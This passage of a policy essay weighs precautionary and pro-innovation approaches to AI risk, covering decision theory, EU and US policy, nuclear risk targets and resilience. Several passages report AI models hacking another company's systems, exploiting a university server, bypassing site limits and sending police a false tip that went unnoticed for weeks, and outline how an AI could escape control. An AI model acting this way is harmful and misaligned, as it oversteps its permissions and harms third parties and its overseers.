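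Sunstein gives the example of a technology that might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but a loss of $10 million hardly matters to a large country, so a sensible government would permit the technology. If the worst case were extinction and the best case slightly cheaper advertising, the same government should refuse. Neither decision requires a probability estimate. Comparing the best and worst cases helps much less when both the possible gain and loss are enormous, as they may be with AI. Sunstein admits that no simple rule works in the hardest cases, but he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a real catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be unwise.

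*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers another defence of worst-case reasoning, arguing that people may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. Suppose a cautious government squares the probability of a good outcome before using it, so that it treats a 90 per cent chance of success as 81 per cent. If L is ten times B, the highest acceptable p falls from about 9.1 to about 4.7 per cent. This form of precaution is coherent, but it needs an estimate of p, as expected value does.

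### Whether catastrophe rules contradict themselves

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that the precautionary principle fails even when it is limited to catastrophes, because any precaution, however sensible it looks, could conceivably lead to a catastrophe in the long run. For instance, a treaty to stop dangerous AI might cause a quarrel that ended in nuclear war. If a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, it forbids the treaty as well.

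Steve Clarke, another philosopher, applied this to AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering in 2005. He argued that versions of the principle strong enough to restrict future technologies give contradictory advice, while weaker versions don't justify the restrictions. A rule by Martin Peterson, for example, excludes any option with a probability above zero of an outcome below some minimum. If both developing AI and refusing it could end in extinction, the rule excludes both.

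Peterson later tried to prove that precaution conflicts with ordinary standards of rational choice. Suppose that two policies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. Policy A has a 90 per cent chance of prosperity and a 9 per cent chance of stagnation, while policy B has a 9 per cent chance of prosperity and a 90 per cent chance of stagnation. One version of the precautionary principle treats the policies as equally good because their risk of extinction is the same, even though almost everyone would prefer A.

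Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objects that Peterson assumes people can compare probabilities and values more completely than they can. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that the conflict remains under much weaker assumptions. A supporter of precaution can still escape this example by comparing extinction risks first and using prosperity to break ties.

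That repair would force the government to choose policy B over policy A if A's chance of extinction were 1.000001 per cent and B's were 1 per cent, even if this meant giving up a good chance of prosperity for a minute reduction in risk. Someone who accepts even one trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods can't give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves results showing how hard it is to combine precaution with any such trade-off.

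The philosopher Daniel Steel offers the best answer to Manson and Clarke. He requires precautions to be proportional, which means they must be consistent and efficient. Consistency means that a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend a precaution that it also forbids. Efficiency means that people should choose the cheapest of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

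To apply this, a government picks the harm it wants to avoid, then finds the lowest standard of evidence at which the rule stops forbidding its own precautions. If a catastrophe only has to be conceivable, the rule forbids both AI and a pause. If the government requires some scientific evidence, it might find enough that AI is dangerous but not that a treaty would lead to nuclear war, and the rule would then support the treaty. If the evidence against a long pause were as strong as the evidence against AI, the government would have to raise the standard further or look for another precaution, such as safety tests.

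Steel's method removes the contradiction without giving p an exact value, but it requires officials to judge that the evidence for one catastrophe is stronger than the evidence for another. People who think nobody can make such comparisons can't use the method.

### Innovate unless failure would be final

An obvious compromise between supporters of innovation and supporters of precaution would be for governments to allow new technologies by default but restrict those whose failure would be irreversible. This would keep the benefits of trial and error where people can recover from mistakes, without using a record of recoverable mistakes to judge the risk of irreversible ones.

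The weak point is deciding when the exception applies. As with the ruin argument, officials must set aside the far-fetched cases. Gardiner does this with his fourth condition, that outcomes must be realistic. But if people knew nothing about the probability of an outcome, they couldn't know that it was realistic. The first and fourth conditions can both hold only if people have some evidence about the probability but not enough to state it precisely.

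Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, face the same difficulty in international law. They argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life already give states a duty to reduce the threat of extinction from AI. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability, but say it is enough that most experts put it above zero. If that were enough, states would have the same duty about almost everything. They also call the probability "non-trivial", which is more useful but sets a threshold that the probability must meet.

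A government restricts the technology if p is above this threshold, t, and permits it if p is below. To match the break-even condition, t must equal B / (B + L), so L must be (1 − t) / t times B. The table shows what different thresholds imply for some of the estimates discussed earlier, although those estimates cover slightly different events and periods.

| Threshold t | Matching ratio of L to B | Sceptics (0.1%) | Superforecasters (0.38%) | AI experts (3%) | Hubinger (over 10%) |
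|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 | restrict | restrict | restrict | restrict |
| 1% | 99 | permit | permit | restrict | restrict |
| 5% | 19 | permit | permit | permit | restrict |

The compromise requires less than a full calculation, because officials only have to decide whether p is above or below t. Everyone in the table agrees that the exception applies if the threshold is 0.01 per cent, but at 1 or 5 per cent they disagree, for the same reason that they disagreed about AI. A government can choose a low threshold to get agreement, but it will then restrict more technologies that would have been harmless.

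People have before now misjudged when the exception applies. The philosopher Jon Elster applied maximin to nuclear power in 1983, and Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for it. Sunstein, who has some sympathy with both of them, says these examples now look "badly out of date".

Distrust of the estimates doesn't settle whether the exception applies either. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model putting p at 10 per cent is right. If the official would put p at zero were the model wrong, the overall estimate should be 5 per cent. If the official would instead put p at 30 per cent, the overall estimate should be 20 per cent. Doubt about a forecast can therefore justify either more precaution or less, depending on what people expect if the forecast is wrong.

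### Asking for a mechanism

Officials could instead ask whether anyone has shown how the catastrophe would happen. Boyer-Kassem considers a version of the precautionary principle that applies where "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists whereby an activity can lead to a catastrophe". This condition excludes catastrophes that are merely conceivable, and it gives both sides a mechanism to investigate.

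The test would have worked well for CFCs, because Molina and Rowland explained how the gases would destroy ozone years before anyone saw the damage. Governments could have acted on the chemistry without any figure for the chance of disaster. The test also helps dismiss the fear of a black hole at CERN. It would have worked badly for asbestos in 1898, when inspectors could see that workers were getting ill but nobody understood how the dust caused cancer. A sensible rule would therefore also accept direct evidence of harm.

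For AI, the mechanism requires a system to pursue a goal its makers didn't intend, resist their attempts to correct it, and be capable enough to overcome everyone who tried to stop it. Researchers can test parts of this in controlled experiments. The hacking of Hugging Face showed that a model under test could break into another company's computers, which is evidence about one of the abilities involved, but it didn't show that any system could defeat humanity. Regulators who demand a demonstration of the whole mechanism may get it only from the catastrophe itself, but if they accept evidence for each step separately, they have to judge how likely the steps are to occur together.

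A mechanism can also be well understood and very unlikely to operate. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. A rule against every activity that could plausibly lead to catastrophe would forbid asteroid defence, but going without a defence could also plausibly lead to catastrophe. To choose between them, people have to compare the chance of misuse with the chance of a natural impact.

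The philosopher David Resnik accepts that plausibility and probability are different. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judges a threat's plausibility by criteria such as whether it fits with established science, resembles known cases and explains the evidence. Experts may agree on these points more easily than on a percentage. But a threat could meet the criteria and still be extremely improbable, so they help identify which dangers deserve attention but not how much to give up to avoid them.

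Dividing the burden of proof may help. Under a proposal by the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, people who want a restriction would first have to provide some evidence of serious or irreversible harm. The developer would then have to supply information about the technology to get approval. A company that is allowed to sell a product until somebody proves it dangerous has a reason not to look for the danger. Requiring developers to supply information can therefore improve the evidence, even if the government never agrees on p.

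Governments can also take stronger measures as the evidence of harm gets stronger. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The economist Alan Randall adds that officials should act on weaker evidence if they will learn something about the danger by taking the precaution.

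A gradual response makes mistakes about p less harmful. With a single threshold of 1 per cent, an official who mistakes 0.9 per cent for 1.1 per cent bans a technology that the rule permits. With a gradual response, the same mistake might mean a few more months of tests. This works only when there are options between permitting a technology and forbidding it. If a company wants to switch on a system that nobody could switch off again, the government has to say yes or no, so it needs a threshold.

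## What governments have done with the principle

Governments have adopted general principles favouring innovation since the 1990s. Some changed officials' decisions, but others had little effect.

### How Europe got an innovation principle

In October 2013 the chief executives of twelve large companies wrote to the presidents of the EU's three main institutions, complaining that European regulators relied too heavily on precaution. They asked the EU to adopt an innovation principle drafted by the European Risk Forum, a think tank in Brussels. The twelve companies, which included the chemical maker BASF, spent €21 billion a year on research, according to the World Economic Forum's *Does Europe dare to innovate?* (2014).

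Corporate Europe Observatory (2018), a group that campaigns against business lobbying, used freedom of information laws to trace the proposal. The forum's members included Bayer, Dow, Chevron and two tobacco companies, all of which sell heavily regulated products. The forum's chairman said the tobacco companies had played no part in the principle, although British American Tobacco was on the list for a 2017 meeting about it. The principle's origin is a good reason to examine it closely but doesn't make it wrong, since heavily regulated companies know a lot about what regulation costs.

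In a joint statement, *Better Framework for Innovation* (2015), BusinessEurope, the forum and a group of industrialists asked officials to check every proposal against an "innovation checklist". The EU's research commissioner endorsed the principle in a speech the same day. The Dutch government took up the principle while chairing the Council, where ministers from the member states meet, and in May 2016 the ministers agreed that officials should apply it. They disagreed about whether to add that it left the precautionary principle intact, and settled on a footnote to the Council of the European Union's *Research and Innovation friendly regulation* (2016), which reads in full: "The Council recalls the precautionary principle."

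The wording changed along the way. Fondazione Giannino Bassetti's *The Innovation Principle* (2013) quotes the original letter, which covered only precautionary laws.

| Text | When it applies | What officials must do about effects on innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives' letter, 2013 | Precautionary legislation | Take them fully into account |
| Business groups' statement, 2015 | Any policy or regulatory proposal | Assess and address them |
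| Council conclusions, 2016 | Any policy or regulatory measure | Take them into account |
| European Commission report, 2018 | Any policy or legislation | Assess them |

An official who has to address a harm to innovation must change the proposal or defend it, while one who only has to assess the harm can describe it and carry on. All four versions call for a more careful estimate of the benefit, B, but none favours new technology by default or helps officials decide how much innovation to give up for more safety. A more careful estimate might correct some of the bias Hayek described, but officials would still be judging each case on its merits, so the EU's principle is not a form of principle-based governance, despite its name.

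### What the European principle changed

The Commission put the principle into practice in 2017 with guidance for officials who draft laws. It also set up "innovation deals", in which companies and public authorities look for flexibility in existing rules. *Study supporting the interim evaluation of the innovation principle* (Renda and Simonelli, 2019), written for the Commission, examined ten legislative proposals. Eight had impact assessments that discussed innovation, mostly without numbers. None of the ten used a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date, or a clause allowing experiments. Renda and Simonelli concluded that the principle's effect had been "limited so far" and that it still had no agreed definition.

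One of the ten proposals was to restrict single-use plastics. Officials presented it as good for innovation, because manufacturers would have to develop new products and ways of doing business. They may well have been right, since limits on CFCs had a similar effect. But the plastics makers' association belonged to the forum that had drafted the principle, and it presumably didn't want the principle used this way. If officials can use the same principle to support or oppose a restriction, they must be basing their decision on something else.

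Trade unions had feared that companies would use the principle as a "torpedo" to sink regulation. The free-market Institute of Economic Affairs makes the opposite complaint, that the EU turned a check on excessive caution into industrial policy. The institute proposes a British version that companies could enforce in court if ministers failed to consider innovation. This would have more force than the EU's version, but ministers could consider innovation and still impose the restriction. The EU's principle did not stop it from adopting the 2024 AI Act, which bans some uses of AI.

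### The Swiss committee's objection

The Swiss government's ethics committee on non-human biotechnology (ECNH) concluded in 2019 that the precautionary principle does not need an innovation principle beside it. Its paper *Does the precautionary principle need to be supplemented?* argues that people who think otherwise have misunderstood precaution in two ways.

Critics think precaution is hostile to innovation. The committee replies that officials should limit a possible harm while researchers collect the missing data on its probability and on the benefits. Precautions can also lead companies to look for safer ways to do the same thing.

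They also think precaution is a way of weighing risks against benefits. The committee replies that nobody can weigh them until the data are available. Before then, the benefits are as uncertain as the harm, so they can't justify releasing a product early. Once researchers know enough, precaution ends and officials can decide whether the risk is acceptable.

This is a good reply to people who call p unknowable but treat B as certain. It is less helpful where the data may never become available. Researchers can learn a lot about a modified crop from a few seasons of field trials. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance of extinction from AI, the precautionary stage, which is meant to be temporary, might last indefinitely. The committee accepts that its approach will delay some products, including some that could help with urgent global problems,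 but it sets no limit on the delay.

### American policy from 1997 to 2025

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It called for private companies to lead the development of the internet, and for governments to keep any necessary law predictable and "minimalist". Thierer treats the framework as a model of permissionless innovation. The framework also led Congress to bar new taxes on internet access in 1998, and led members of the World Trade Organization to agree that year not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions.

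The internet suited trial and error, because online shops could fail one at a time. But Clinton's officials did not extend the principle to encryption, which they feared would help criminals and foreign enemies. They restricted exports of software with strong encryption and did not lift most of the limits until 2000.

Vice-President JD Vance applied a similar principle to AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He added that this didn't mean ignoring every concern about safety. The American and British governments declined to sign the summit's declaration.

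The administration's AI Action Plan, which followed in July 2025, called on agencies to remove rules that hold back AI. As JD Supra's *AI Legal Watch* (2025) notes, it also encouraged open-weight models, which anyone can download, because of their "geostrategic value". Nobody can recall these models once they are released, so the government applied the principle to an irreversible step. The plan also called for federal tests of whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

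In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws, in the name of a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also called for withholding part of a federal broadband fund of about $21 billion from states with "onerous" AI laws. In this case the principle had practical consequences for state governments.

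Some states had already moved in the same direction. In April 2025 Montana passed the first "right to compute" law, which allows the state to restrict people's lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest. It would be harder to show that a particular limit on AI was necessary, because the state would need evidence of how much the limit lowered the risk. The law therefore makes estimates of how much a limit lowers risk central to any dispute, and puts the burden of providing them on the government.

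### The withdrawal of two models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Kevin Hassett, head of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested testing new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. In May Trump withdrew an order on the subject hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. He signed a nearly identical version on 2 June, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

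*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, opens with a commitment not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It then sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

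Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

The government had learned of a possible way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method involved asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and it had revealed only a few minor, already known weaknesses. Anthropic said other companies' models could find the same weaknesses, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company had an obvious interest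 in saying so. If it is right, though, withdrawing Fable hardly lowered the risk, because an attacker could have used another model. Officials may have feared worse uses of the same method, but they published no threshold and no estimate of the danger.

The Commerce Department let some approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. DW reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the ban. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it more widely only after the government agreed in July.

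The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a stark contradiction of the June order. The contradiction is more political than legal, because the order's promise about licences covered only the voluntary framework, and another clause preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, so the principle in the executive order gave companies little protection once officials were alarmed.

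The withdrawal also had a downside that a serious innovation principle would have required someone to consider. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France warned American leaders at a summit in June that if the United States could switch off a model overnight, that would hurt the economies that relied on American AI and the companies that sold it. Chinese open-weight models can't be switched off this way, because customers can run them on their own computers.

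The US government completed its voluntary framework in August but kept it secret. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, that outsiders don't know which models it covers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release but wants it to publish the thresholds. Officials published a threshold for encryption, so exporters could look up the key length that required a licence, while the government kept its own methods secret. Companies can plan around a published threshold, even a strict one, much more easily than around an official's discretion.

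### Principle and reaction

In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's post, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Bloomberg reported that in November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

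When Trump called the danger a "hoax", he was closer to giving a very low estimate of extinction risk, without any supporting calculation, than to applying the principle that innovation is good. Someone who favours innovation because nobody can estimate the danger has no grounds for calling the danger imaginary.

The administration relied on its principle mainly when it had no specific danger in mind, as when it campaigned against state laws and supported open models. It made exceptions when it saw a specific threat. Mythos's hacking ability prompted the June order, and a report of one method for bypassing Fable's safeguards prompted the export ban. The administration had withdrawn the May draft because of competition with China, but that concern did not prevent the ban a few weeks later.

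The administration did not publish a probability of catastrophe for any of these decisions. It acted much as if it allowed innovation by default and made an exception for serious threats, but nobody outside it could tell what would trigger the exception. Officials could also see the threat of hacking demonstrated, unlike that of human extinction.

### A field governed by numbers

American nuclear regulators have published how much risk they are willing to accept, which no government has yet done for AI. In a 1986 policy statement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set two goals for the risk to people who live near a nuclear plant. Their risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk of dying in all other accidents. Their risk of dying of cancer caused by the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk of dying of cancer from all other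 causes.

At the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first goal came to 5 in 10 million a year. About 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, which made the second goal 2 in a million.

Nobody could check such small risks by counting deaths, so engineers calculate them from more common events. They start with something that might go wrong, then work out how likely each safety system is to fail. The figures below are invented to show the method.

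| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The plant loses its outside power supply | 5% a year |
| Both backup generators fail | 0.25% |
| Nobody restores power before the reactor core melts | 10% |
| All three happen | 0.00125% a year, or 1 in 80,000 |

Engineers add up the chances of thousands of such sequences to get the yearly chance of serious core damage. The commission's benchmarks are 1 in 10,000 for such damage and 1 in 100,000 for an accident that releases a lot of radiation before people can leave. If such a release had a 3 per cent chance of killing someone who lived nearby, that person's yearly risk of dying this way would be 3 in 10 million, which meets the first goal.

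The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. In the table, each generator has a 5 per cent chance of failing, which makes the chance of losing both 0.25 per cent. If one in ten failures had a cause that disabled both generators, the chance of losing both would rise to about 0.7 per cent, and the chance of the whole sequence to about 1 in 28,000. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and a tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. The plant's owner had calculated three years earlier that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences, but had not acted on the figure.

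### How the numbers compare with real accidents

The first large American study of the probability of reactor accidents, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen and published in 1975, estimated that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year. Reviewers found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In 1979, a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years in total by then, so if Rasmussen's figure was right, the chance of such an accident was about 2.5 per cent.

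The study's detailed findings proved more useful than its estimate of the overall probability. It had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important sources of risk, and both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island. Regulators could have used those findings to improve training even if they thought the estimate was worthless.

Power plants worldwide have had three major accidents in which cores melted, affecting five reactors, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. (This excludes partial meltdowns at some early plants.) The commission's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year implies two expected accidents over that period and about a 32 per cent chance of three or more. The record is therefore consistent with the benchmark, but it can't show that today's plants meet it. The commission also wrote its goals for American reactors, which had a very different design from Chernobyl's.

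The goals also count only deaths from radiation, which leaves out some of the worst effects of an accident. The Fukushima accident forced well over 100,000 people from their homes, and the evacuation killed far more people than radiation has. A plant could meet both of the commission's goals and still carry a significant risk of a disaster like that.

Even in this field, regulators don't decide everything by numbers. In 2012, in response to Fukushima, the commission ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators. It classed these as necessary for adequate protection, which meant it did not have to weigh their cost. But in 2015 it decided not to require filters that would trap radioactive material released through emergency vents, because its staff estimated that the cancer risk was already far below the published goal.

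An AI regulator could copy the nuclear limit much more easily than the calculation behind it, because nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of an AI catastrophe. The published estimates of AI risk are far above the limit. Hubinger's figure of about 1 per cent a year is 20,000 times the nuclear limit for accidental deaths. Even the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the period, is about 100 times the limit.

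The nuclear limit isn't necessarily the right one for AI. Regulators could be strict with nuclear plants partly because coal and gas could supply the same electricity, whereas advanced AI might bring cures that people couldn't get any other way.

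## Policies that do not need an agreed probability

Nobody has failure rates for AI like those for nuclear reactors. Some researchers have therefore looked for policies that would make sense whether the danger is large or small, so that people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe could still agree on what to do.

### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but to spread slowly and stay under human control. They accept that other experts disagree and that evidence probably won't settle the argument. They therefore argue that governments should prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

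A compromise between the two sides may not achieve this, because a defence against one danger can make another worse. Having only a few companies able to build a superintelligent system, with governments watching them closely, helps if the main danger is that such a system escapes control. But if the main danger is people who use AI to attack others or gain power, it helps if everyone else has good AI too.

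Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a term they take from Wildavsky and use to mean preparing in advance to limit harm wherever it comes from. They sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Measures | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Protect society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Still help |
| Build knowledge and skill | Research on AI risks, openness from developers, technical experts in government | Still help |
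| Prepare defences and warnings | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Still help |
| Spread AI and its regulation widely | Open models, competition, several regulators instead of one | Might make it harder to control |

The 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* suggests that security experts could use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, which currently have poor defences. It adds that someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments could track dangerous materials and require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would also work against an attacker who never used AI.

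Their autumn follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, agrees with people who fear extinction that governments spend far too little on preventing disasters. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, but governments didn't pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward disaster relief more than preparation. They also think warnings of extinction, though sincere, are wrong and draw attention away from better-understood dangers. The press covered the summer's hacking by AI agents far less than Coxon's resignation.

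Even the case for this spending depends on a probability. At $2 a person, the world would pay about $16 billion a year to avoid a loss of roughly $4.5 trillion. Leaving aside the lives saved, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by at least 0.36 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations like this for extinction through AI, but not for pandemics.

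### Why they think restriction raises the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, their term for trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They think it would be very hard to enforce. AI has no bottleneck like the scarce materials for a nuclear bomb. Many organisations know how to build it, and rivals catch up with the leading models within months.

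They also think restriction would make society more fragile. If thousands of products used the same model, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit them all, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers would have the access they need to study the most advanced models. And if someone stole a model or found a much cheaper way to train one, a society that had relied on restriction would have little else to protect it.

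This is a strong argument against relying on restriction alone, but a weaker one against combining restriction with resilience, because a government can license the most powerful models and also pay for better security in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Even if restriction delays attackers by only a few months, a hospital can use that time to fix its software.

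### If the risk is high

A policy meant to work under any assumptions also has to work if AI is very dangerous. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and expects a profound jump in its abilities within two to ten years. If that happens, spreading AI widely could be disastrous. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing this policy cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

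Support for wide access depends partly on a low estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that many competing AIs are safer than a few. He said he would change his mind if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose "a material extinction risk".

The other resilience measures have much broader support. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but says their policy conclusions may be right, because the more dangerous the technology is, the more important it is not to slow down work on defences. A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, says there is no expert consensus that extinction is likely, but still calls for companies to disclose dangerous abilities and for governments to test high-risk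 models.

People can also agree to prepare for a slowdown without agreeing that they need one. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend "low-regret" steps that would let governments slow automated AI research later and would have little downside if the danger proved overblown. AI company employees made a similar request in their open letter. As Mowshowitz points out, they asked for the tools to slow development, so people could sign the letter even if they thought it was too early to use them.

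### Choosing the policy that fails least badly

Robust decision making is a more systematic way to look for policies that don't depend on a forecast. It grew out of Robert Lempert and Steven Popper's work at RAND in the early 1990s on climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), they and Steven Bankes asked which actions today would suit our long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring.

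The method has four steps.

1. People propose policies and decide what they want to achieve.
2. A computer works out how each policy would perform in many possible futures, often thousands, without treating any of them as the best guess.
3. Analysts look for what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
4. People change the policy to deal with those failures, and the computer tests it again.

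One way to compare the results is by regret. As *Lecture 04*, a set of teaching notes, defines it,

regret = value of the best policy in that future − value of the chosen policy in that future

Suppose a government is considering three policies. Under full speed, it does nothing to slow AI or prepare for harm. Under resilience, it allows development but pays for defences. Under restriction, it stops companies from building more powerful models for several years. The values below are invented, and the figures in brackets show regret.

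| Policy | AI stays safe | People misuse AI | AI escapes control | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 (0) | 20 (50) | −1,000 (900) | 900 |
| Resilience | 95 (5) | 70 (0) | −800 (700) | 700 |
| Restriction | 60 (40) | 50 (20) | −100 (0) | 40 |

Restriction is the best policy by this measure because its worst-case regret is the smallest. But if the analysts leave out the future in which AI escapes control, the worst-case regrets become 50, 5 and 40, and resilience is best. The result therefore depends on which futures they think are realistic enough to include. They would presumably leave out an alien invasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention as a danger that governments sensibly don't worry much about. Leaving out a future treats its probability as negligible, but any future they include can determine which policy is best, even if it is extremely unlikely.

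The values are also open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor might say that restriction would make an escape more damaging, because society would have fewer defences. If restriction's value in the future with an escape were −900 instead of −100, its greatest regret would be 100 and resilience's would be 5, so resilience would be best even with all three futures included.

Instead of choosing by greatest regret, analysts could count the futures in which a policy does well. Resilience does well in two of the three. But the count changes if analysts divide one future into several, and counting the possible intentions of Alexander's aliens has the same problem.

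A more useful approach is to calculate the probability of escape at which the decision changes. If the other two futures are equally likely, resilience has a lower average regret than restriction when the chance of escape is below about 3.8 per cent. The government then only has to decide whether the chance is above or below that figure, though this is the same threshold problem that arose for rules with an exception for catastrophe.

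### Triggers

Lempert and his colleagues favour policies that change as new information arrives. Lempert (2015) recommends seeking robustness through "adaptive strategies that evolve over time". One such strategy is a trigger, a commitment to act when people observe a particular ability or failure. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company won't release it until outside experts have tested its safeguards.

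AI companies call these if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares the early ones to the first version of a product, which a company releases with known faults and then improves. He accepts that many are vague and poorly justified, but thinks waiting for methods as thorough as the nuclear industry's could take decades. This approach improves safety rules by trial and error, which works poorly when a mistake can't be undone.

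In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands, and another sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic responded to these observed failures by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards are reliable.

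The false tip also shows that a trigger can fail when an incident goes unnoticed. The model sent the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. The tip did little harm because the police system marked it as spam, but the same delay could be disastrous if a model were copying itself to other computers. Anthropic says its new tools blocked all the reported cases in tests, but that doesn't show how they would handle cases nobody has noticed.

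### Proposals to pace development

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, that no incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress.

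Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait. People would then have time to study each model before using it to build the next.

The essay *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that the company alone decides when its work is good enough. Amodei had proposed a partial remedy in September, in which outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their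 trade secrets.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay that sets Anthropic back may do little to slow the field, since its competitors can keep developing their own models. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents someone from stealing the new model.

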